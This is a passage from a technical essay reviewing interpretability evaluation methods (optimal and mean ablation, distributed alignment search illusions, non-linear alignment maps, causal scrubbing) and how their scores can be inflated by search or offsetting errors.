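a* = argmin over a of E[KL(M(x) ‖ M_a(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction on prompt x, and M_a(x) is its prediction when the component is set to the constant a. No formula gives a*, so the paper estimates it by gradient descent, starting from the component's average activation.

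They distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. It deletes information that the model needs, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also "spoof" later components by inserting false information. For example, a model might rely on one component to tell two inputs apart and be certain of its answer on each. If the component supplied no information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of about 0.69. If ablation instead gives the component its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

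Li and Janson prove that no other prompt-independent replacement does less damage on average. Let g(a) be the average divergence with constant a. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the prompt, its expected divergence is an average of g over the values it draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). This result covers zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation. It doesn't cover ablation with a matched corrupted prompt, because that prompt shares words with the original and so carries some information about it.

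Li and Janson found that for the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, optimal ablation caused 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. They also searched for circuits under each method. With 1,000 edges, the circuit found with optimal ablation had a divergence 62% lower than the one found with mean ablation and 88% lower than the one found with resample ablation.

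The least damaging replacement is a conservative test of whether a single component matters, because any damage that remains is hard to attribute to the test itself. But a circuit claim also implies that everything outside the circuit matters little, and the least damaging replacement is the most lenient test of that.

Fitting the constants also gives the contributor more to optimise. Li and Janson's search trains the constants while it chooses the edges, since the best constants depend on the circuit. Each head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers and each MLP layer 768, so fitting one constant vector per component means fitting about 18,000 numbers. These numbers are the same for every prompt, but they can still encode information about the task. If "yes" is the right answer to 80% of the questions in a test set, constants that favour "yes" will help any circuit. However, a normalised score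 may rise less than the raw divergence falls, because fitted constants also improve the fully ablated model.

Li and Janson found that, under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one had a divergence only 29% lower. Under the older methods, searches found smaller circuits with divergences 84–85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods had penalised the hand-built circuit for spoofing, which seems plausible given how carefully researchers had studied it. But the gap could also be smaller under optimal ablation because its fitted constants compensate for a circuit's faults, bringing the scores of good and mediocre circuits closer together.

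Fitting the constants before anyone submits a circuit could limit this freedom. Mueller and colleagues do something similar when they use optimal ablation to search for circuits. They fit each component's constant in advance on training prompts and stop when the loss on validation prompts no longer improves. A contributor can't adapt such constants to a particular circuit, but the constants are no longer optimal once many components are ablated together.

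### Scores above 1

A faithfulness score based on logit differences has no upper limit. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a circuit that scored 3.48. They studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, handles sentences that lead readers to a wrong interpretation. Most readers of "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill, but the next word could be "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller measured the model's preference between the two continuations.

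The circuit consisted of 65 features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations as a large set of features, most of them inactive. A 155-feature circuit for another type of sentence scored 0.20. In both cases Hanna and Mueller kept all the features in the model's embedding and first layer without counting them as part of the circuit, which can also affect the score.

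They took the score of 3.48 as a sign that the circuit lacked many features with the opposite effect, and said they could not claim to have found the full mechanism. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly toward 1, which supports this explanation. Averaging may also have contributed, because they calculated a ratio for each sentence and then took the mean over only 24 sentences of each type. If 23 of them had scored 1, a single sentence with a score of about 60 would have produced 3.48.

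This circuit would pass a gate of "at least 0.9", which rejects only circuits that recover too little of the behaviour. Its score of 3.48 is 2.48 away from 1, whereas an empty circuit's score of 0 is only 1 away.

An upper limit on the score helps, but a contributor can still reach the middle of the accepted range by making two mistakes that offset each other. In the earlier example, the model has a logit difference of 3.5, or 0.5 when fully ablated. A circuit that lacks an important name mover has a logit difference of 2.6 and scores 0.7. If the contributor also drops a negative name mover and the difference rises by 0.9, the score becomes exactly 1. Scores based on KL divergence are harder to raise in this way because they can't exceed 1, and any departure from the model's own predictions lowers them, whichever answer it favours.

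### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) faced these choices in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

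During the search, Gao and colleagues set each deleted node to its average value over the training text. They also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits of each pruned model, but said they weren't sure this was justified.

They think full confidence in a circuit requires some form of causal scrubbing. This would involve swapping activations that are claimed to have the same meaning, and checking that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without hurting performance. Their circuits did not fully meet this standard, and even the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

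Good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Patching from the other prompt leaves the name in place, so the circuit can omit the part of the model that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

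Gao and colleagues then answer three objections to mean ablation:

- It can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than help it.
- Its effects on performance are unpredictable. They expect this to add noise and make circuits look worse on average, not better.
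- It removes variation that the model may rely on. To make this less likely to be a serious problem, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed.

The first two replies are reasonable for a circuit that someone proposes before testing it, but much weaker for one found by a search. Even if ablation helps in only one case out of a million, an algorithm that looks for the smallest circuit with a low loss may find that case.

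*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives evidence that this happens. The researcher trained small sparse models on children's stories and pruned them in nearly the same way. One normal task was to continue a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the normal task.

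A faithfulness score would probably be low for that example, because the full model is unlikely to favour those answers. Gao and colleagues' threshold uses task loss instead, so a circuit can pass whether the full model already had the behaviour or pruning created it.

Other failures occurred on tasks the model could do. In the full model, one head attended mainly to the person's name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. Gao and colleagues' check, which ablates the circuit, wouldn't necessarily reveal either problem, since a node can be necessary in the full model and do something different in the circuit.

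The post also describes how ablation can help a circuit reach a low loss. Before computing logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream in the full model has size 100 and a component of 10 in the direction of the right answer, a ratio of 0.1. If pruning leaves a stream of size 10 with a component of 2, the ratio doubles to 0.2, even though most of the signal is gone. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

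These results are inconclusive for mean ablation, because the researcher mostly used zero ablation, which had given smaller circuits. The researcher acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with around 100 extra nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. The models also had only two layers. Still, the rescaling effect doesn't depend on the replacement being exactly zero, and the switch to zero ablation is itself an example of choosing a test because it improved the score.

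A commenter on the post, who had seen similar problems in other work, suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't score well just because one combination happens to favor it. The adversary would have to choose the same nodes for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and break good circuits too.

Gao and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They tested long lists on the full model, with nothing ablated, and it made the predicted mistakes.

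## Learned subspaces that show effects the whole activation does not

A circuit claim can go beyond listing heads and layers to say that one direction within a component's activation carries a particular piece of information, such as which of two names came first. Researchers often find such a direction by training it to change the model's output, then cite the size of the change as evidence for the claim, so the score is the same quantity that the search maximised. These learned directions often change the output more than replacing the entire activation does, which is strange because the entire activation includes the direction.

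### Patching one direction

Subspace patching is activation patching that copies only part of a component's activation from a run on one prompt, the source, into a run on another, the base. Let s and b be the activations on the source and base prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

b′ = b + ((s − b) · v) v

It matches the source along v and the base in every direction perpendicular to v.

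Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find v by training. The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm with named variables. For indirect object identification, the algorithm might work out whether the repeated name comes first and then output the other name. It predicts an output c for the case where that variable takes its value from the source prompt and everything else stays as in the base prompt. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v by gradient descent to minimise

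loss(v) = − average of log p(c | base prompt, b′)

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace, which can have several dimensions, by minimizing a cross-entropy loss. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the hypothesized algorithm's prediction.

### A direction made of two unrelated ones

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching a learned direction can change the output as intended even though the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies between prompts, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is always zero, but the output would change if it weren't. The source activation is (5, 0) and the base activation is (1, 0).

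The difference between the activations is (4, 0), and its component along v = (1, 1)/√2 is 4/√2. Patching along v therefore adds (2, 2) to the base and gives (3, 2). This moves the second coordinate by 2, half the difference between the activations in the first coordinate, to a value it never takes on any prompt, and the output changes. Patching both coordinates in full gives (5, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, as does patching either coordinate alone.

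If v is at an angle φ to the first coordinate, the second coordinate moves by 4 cos φ sin φ. This is largest at 45 degrees, where v mixes the two coordinates equally. A search that rewards bigger effects would tend to find this mixture.

A transformer's MLP layers allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore don't affect the MLP's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the rest form its row space.

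Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a subspace that encodes the position of the repeated name. They paired prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which position to avoid. If a patch transfers this signal from the other prompt, the name movers should attend to the wrong name. They measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At a 100% reduction the two logits are equal, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

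| What the researchers patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The logit difference is typically 3.5. Patching along the learned MLP direction reduces it to about 1.9, while patching the whole MLP activation raises it to about 3.8. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminates most of the direction's effect, even though patching that part alone does nothing.

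The test prompts used different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding an effective direction in the original MLP reveals little about what it had learned.

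The same pattern was stronger for facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" along a learned direction could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when the null-space part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

Editing a fact that a model has learned can also succeed by opening a route that the model doesn't normally use. ROME edits a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer, and earlier researchers had found that this works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a patch-like intervention on a single direction closely approximates the edit. Once they removed the intervention's null-space part, it barely raised the probability of the false answer.

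They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. The MLP's activations vary with the information passing through the residual stream, and its output matrix can write in the direction that the later component depends on. If this is right, a contributor could submit a separate claim for each of these layers, each with a measurable effect.

### Is the effect an illusion?

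In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, objected to the test, the strength of the evidence and the word "illusion".

Wu and colleagues object to the test using a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x. The third value normally carries the signal. Part of that direction lies in the null space, because adding 1 to the second value and subtracting 2 from the third leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues removed this part and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained, and the test would classify the direction as an illusion even though it carries the signal.

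The original code rescales the vector to length 1 after removing its null-space part. Wu and colleagues didn't, and the 20% loss comes from that omission. Rescaling removes the loss entirely, although they write that it would make the loss larger. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. But the test still can't distinguish the illusory direction in the toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has the same rescaled remainder and so also passes. The remainders match because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. In a real MLP, where the output depends on 768 directions, removing the null-space part made a large difference.

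Wu and colleagues also consider 4% accuracy a failure to find anything. Their own DAS runs gave about the same figure for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They distrust the percentage drop in logit difference because it can be large when behaviour barely changes. For example, the logit difference halves if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. This concern is fair, but here the odds in favour of the right name fell from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect this size would together change the model's answer.

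The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may have found a direction that only makes the model produce "Rome", and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues say DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples, which the experiment on names had.

The rest of the dispute is about what a successful patch is evidence of. Wu and colleagues focus on how the network responds to interventions. If a direction changes the answer, they regard that as a fact about the network, and would treat well-supported cases as "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does when nobody intervenes. They admit that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that cancel out, and that a patch along one direction would then separate them.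 They think this unlikely, because directions with the same effect exist even in random weights and because near-exact cancellation should be rare. They also concede that their argument treats heads and MLP layers as natural units. If activations can be mixed across components, it is much harder to call the direction illusory.

An acceptance gate for circuits needs the second standard, because a circuit claim describes how the model carries out a behaviour. A direction that works may be enough for someone who only wants to steer or edit the model.

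### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, treat the illusion as a special case of something more common. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. The output here is the log odds of the source prompt's answer over the base prompt's. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the state by (d · Δ)d. To first order, meaning that the response is treated as linear, the effect is

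e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one or more of the directions can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number.

Their example has two coordinates, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. The learned direction, halfway between Δ and w, has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The prompts don't differ in the second coordinate, but patching along the learned direction raises it by 0.354, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by the same amount. The negative contribution comes from how the state was divided, so it isn't evidence that a mechanism in the model opposes the answer. If w is (0, 1) instead,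 the whole patch has no effect while the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as in the illusion.

When all prompt pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average change in state. In the simplest tasks, where every pair contrasts the same two answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output. At that angle the maximum is about 3.3 times the whole effect, and a researcher can calculate it before training anything.

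The tests covered fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The first site was the final state at the last position, from which the model computes its logits. Patching that whole state makes the model give exactly the source prompt's output, so the true effect, T, is known. Patching only the subspace that DAS learned with its usual cross-entropy loss had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. Cross-entropy keeps favoring higher confidence even after the patched model is more confident than the unpatched model is on the source prompt.

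The researchers then changed only the objective. They started from the same initial directions but penalised the squared distance between each pair's effect and that pair's T. The median result was within 3% of T, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

Inside the network, whole-state patching usually produces only part of T. In six smaller models, the effect of cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded that of whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training with squared error toward T didn't help much there, because T was too high a target. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned effects came close to it.

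In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, was given a film review to complete: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T. When the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T, so the patch had worked mainly by changing where later heads attend.

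The same comparison affects how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating linguistic information in models. The published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 entries, while the other methods beat it in 76 of 600. DAS was the only method in the ranking whose objective rewarded a larger effect. Ranking by effect size therefore favours methods that optimise effect size, whether or not they locate the information better.

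The problem does not always show up in IIA. In 317 of the 1,103 cases of excess at the final state, DAS and whole-state patching both got every test pair right, so their IIA was identical even though DAS had pushed the output further.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Patch the site alone and also together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, and use whichever setup gives it the larger effect on the training prompts.
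2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with later attention patterns frozen. For "cherished", the reference is 0.102 T and the ratio is 8.5. For the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", the reference at layer 12 is about zero while the learned effect is 0.49 T, so the third step applies. The full check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, which is few enough for a gate.

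However, the check measures only the size of an effect. In the toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and the check does not flag it. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful after further tests also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to discount the excess, but the claim about the direction may still be right. The reference is also incomplete where the network's own effect depends on three or more regions together.

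### Patches outside the model's usual range

In the first example, the second coordinate never took the value 2 on a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patches often create states that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. With enough patches of this kind, some will land outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, in real models and found that all three shifted activations away from the natural ones.

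A patch can push a state outside its usual range without affecting the output if the unusual part lies in the null space of everything that follows. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, and call a case pernicious if the patch activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way the test doesn't reveal. The same state can be harmless for a claim about a whole layer but misleading for a claim about the steps within it. Grant and colleagues add a training penalty to keep patched states closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, but it targets all divergence, harmless or not.

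*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that rejecting patches far from natural activations doesn't work, though it would be a simpler rule. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt and become active only when a patch pushes later activations out of their usual range. Switching them off shows which successful patches depended on them.

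On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from planted pathways, as long as the pathways showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons. Two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance on this task at identifying the successes that needed a planted pathway. The patched states from those successes tended to be closer to natural states than those from genuine successes.

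Liu and Chen had more success looking further downstream. They forced each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons left their usual range, but poorly on most of the models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

Experiments with planted pathways show that DAS will use a shortcut if one exists, but they don't measure how often shortcuts exist. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neuron activations outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where DAS still sometimes succeeded at choosing "is" or "are" after Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of those successes depended on unusual activity.

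These low rates are consistent with the thousands of sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an excess, because the two tests measure different things. A learned direction can redirect attention and change the output while every later neuron stays within its normal range. Comparison with whole-state patching would then show an excess that the neuron test misses.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

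DAS looks for a variable in a linear subspace of the activation space. Networks may also encode information non-linearly, so researchers have tried more flexible alignment maps, which translate activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The map converts the activation into new coordinates, the researcher patches some of them, and the inverse map converts the result back into an activation.

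Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
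- The network has enough neurons in the right order to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show why a match must exist. Each hidden state corresponds to only one input, so a sufficiently complex map can identify where each patched piece came from, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a hidden state that produces that answer. The computation that the claim attributes to the network then happens in the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. They argue that the second assumption holds closely in practice, and they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

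The fifth assumption limits the theorem to networks that can do the task. Without a patch, applying a map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the map can't correct mistakes the network makes on unpatched runs. But IIA is measured only on patched runs, and in practice a flexible map can reach a high IIA on a network that has learned nothing.

The researchers first used a small network that takes two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. The most complex map reached more than 80% even before the network was trained.

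They then tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second name introduced. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm even with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, and achieved perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

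Training can fail to find a match even when one exists in principle. For the simpler network, the researchers also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it. IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it.

The main argument for restricting alignment maps is that a simple map leaves more of the computation to the network. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would want from a measure of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes achieved higher IIA than the network's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. A linear map will also miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly.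 The same trade-off came up in an earlier debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of a network, and was never resolved.

Competition favours flexible maps, and non-linear projections won the causal-variable track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. They may well have found real variables, but a high score alone can't establish that. An organiser could limit the map's complexity in advance and run the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the score isn't evidence that the map found something the network learned.

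Testing on held-out prompts exposes some of these failures. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed to generalise and IIA was low. But the illusory MLP direction passed a test with new names and templates. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the DAS effect still exceeded the true effect on held-out templates in all thirteen models they tested on the two-name version of the task.

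## Errors that cancel in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole claim at once, including what each part computes and which parts don't matter, whereas DAS tests one variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in December 2022. If a claim is right, swapping the activations it treats as interchangeable shouldn't change the model's average performance. But the average can also stay the same when the claim is wrong, because the swaps may make some answers better and others worse.

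In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wanted something close to an acceptance gate, a procedure that would let people trust results from many researchers, or from an automated search, without relying on anyone's good will. They did not think causal scrubbing had achieved this, and they described several ways to fool it.

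### Turning a claim into swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- G is a graph of the model's computation, including the calculation of its loss.
- I is a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- c is a mapping from the nodes of I to nodes of G. Every edge in I must have a counterpart in G.

Any node of G that the mapping leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis.

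In one of Redwood's examples, each input contains three numbers and a right answer, true or false. Under the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is above 3, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Component C and the third number don't matter. Scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and set its right answer aside.
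2. D should be true for this input. Draw another input for which D should be true, say (1, 9, 2).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is above 3, say (2, 8, 5). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, say (0, 4, 6). For C, draw any input.
4. A should use only the first number, so keep the 2 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B the same way, keeping its second number.
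5. Run the components on these inputs and compare the model's output with the answer set aside in step 1.

The model never runs on (5, 6, 7) itself. A takes the opposite value from the one it would have on that input, which is allowed under the hypothesis because only D's value should affect the output.

The average loss over many such runs is the scrubbed loss. Redwood converts it to a percentage:

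loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, and L_shuffled is its loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. Scores can be above 100% or below zero.

Causal scrubbing can be a demanding test. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. In a two-layer model, a simple version of the usual account of how they work recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting information flow along several more paths. These percentages use a different baseline. They are shares of the 0.053 gap between the loss Chan and colleagues measured for the original model (0.160) and the loss when the induction heads received a different text (0.213).

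*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on small hand-built programs for which the right explanation was known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the paper scored all 24 hypotheses about that order. The right order had a scrubbed loss of zero, as did the harmless variant that swaps the first two digits. Hypotheses that got more steps wrong had higher losses. But the method failed on two programs that gave wrong answers.

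### Two wrong claims with perfect scores

The first program should compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two input bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Instead, it returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit.

Under this hypothesis, scrubbing may replace any input with one that has the same second bit. That leaves the first bit random, so the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the input was.

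| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation and report that the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Strictly, Redwood's formula gives 0/0, because shuffling the right answers also produces an error of 0.5. The program is no better than guessing, so there is no performance to explain, and a gate could reasonably leave it unscored.

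In their other example, which is harder to dismiss, the input is a list of three digits from 0 to 9 followed by either 1 or −1, such as [4, 9, 6, 1]. The program should add the four numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter.

Scrubbing now draws the last number from a random input. For [4, 9, 6, 1], the right answer is 20, but the program outputs 22. If scrubbing changes the 1 to −1, the output falls to 20, which is correct. For [4, 9, 6, −1], the right answer is 18, but the program outputs 20. If scrubbing changes the −1 to 1, the output rises to 22, which is 4 too high.

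| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Original error | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Random answers give an error of about 6, so the program does much better than chance. The formula gives (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

Errors can cancel here because the program makes mistakes that a swap can happen to correct. Suppose the program's answers were too high by some other amount k. For k between 0 and 2, the false hypothesis would raise the average error by 1 − k/2. The error would rise from 0 to 1 for a perfect program, and from 1 to 1.5 for a program with an offset of 1. With an offset of 2 or more, it would not rise. But even for the perfect program, the false hypothesis would recover about 83% of the loss, enough to pass a gate set at 80%.

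The choice of loss also matters. With squared error, scrubbing the program that has the offset of 2 would raise the average loss from 4 to 6 and reveal the mistake. Squared error wouldn't help with XOR, where every error is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing.

Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with models that do a task badly. Even when a model is accurate, errors can cancel if the gate uses a score with no best possible value, such as the logit difference, because rises on some prompts can offset falls on others.

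### Mistakes that pay for other mistakes

Two false parts of a claim can also cancel each other out, if one makes the model look better than it is and the other makes it look worse. Chan and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

A hypothesis may leave out a helpful component and a harmful one whose effects offset each other, as in the earlier example of the name movers. Chan and colleagues don't expect the effects to match exactly very often, but they say it might happen if a researcher keeps adding helpful components until the score comes out right, as a contributor aiming at a threshold would.

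A hypothesis can also supply information that the model lacks. In Chan and colleagues' example, a model can either guess a bit that it cannot work out or answer "I don't know" and score 0. A right guess scores 2 in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess scores −1 in easy mode and −20 in hard mode. The best policy is to guess in easy mode, for an average score of 0.5, and decline in hard mode, for a score of 0. If the modes are equally common, the overall average is 0.25.

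The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Suppose the reference input is in hard mode and the correct bit is 1. Scrubbing is equally likely to replace it with another hard input whose correct bit is 1, on which the model declines, or with an easy input on which the model guesses 1, which scores 10. The average in hard mode rises from 0 to 5. In easy mode it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the model declines on half the replacements. Overall, the score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, because scrubbing chooses replacements using the hypothesis, which supplies the correct answers in hard mode.

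A gate that set only a minimum scrubbed score would accept this hypothesis. It would be rejected on its own if the gate required the scrubbed score to match the original, but a contributor could still get it accepted by combining it with something that lowers the score back into range.

The third way is to break up errors that normally occur together. Suppose a model's output contains random interference with a variance of 4, made up of two identical halves. If the hypothesis lets scrubbing draw the halves from different inputs, they partly cancel and the variance falls to 2, so the scrubbed model has a smaller squared error than the real one.

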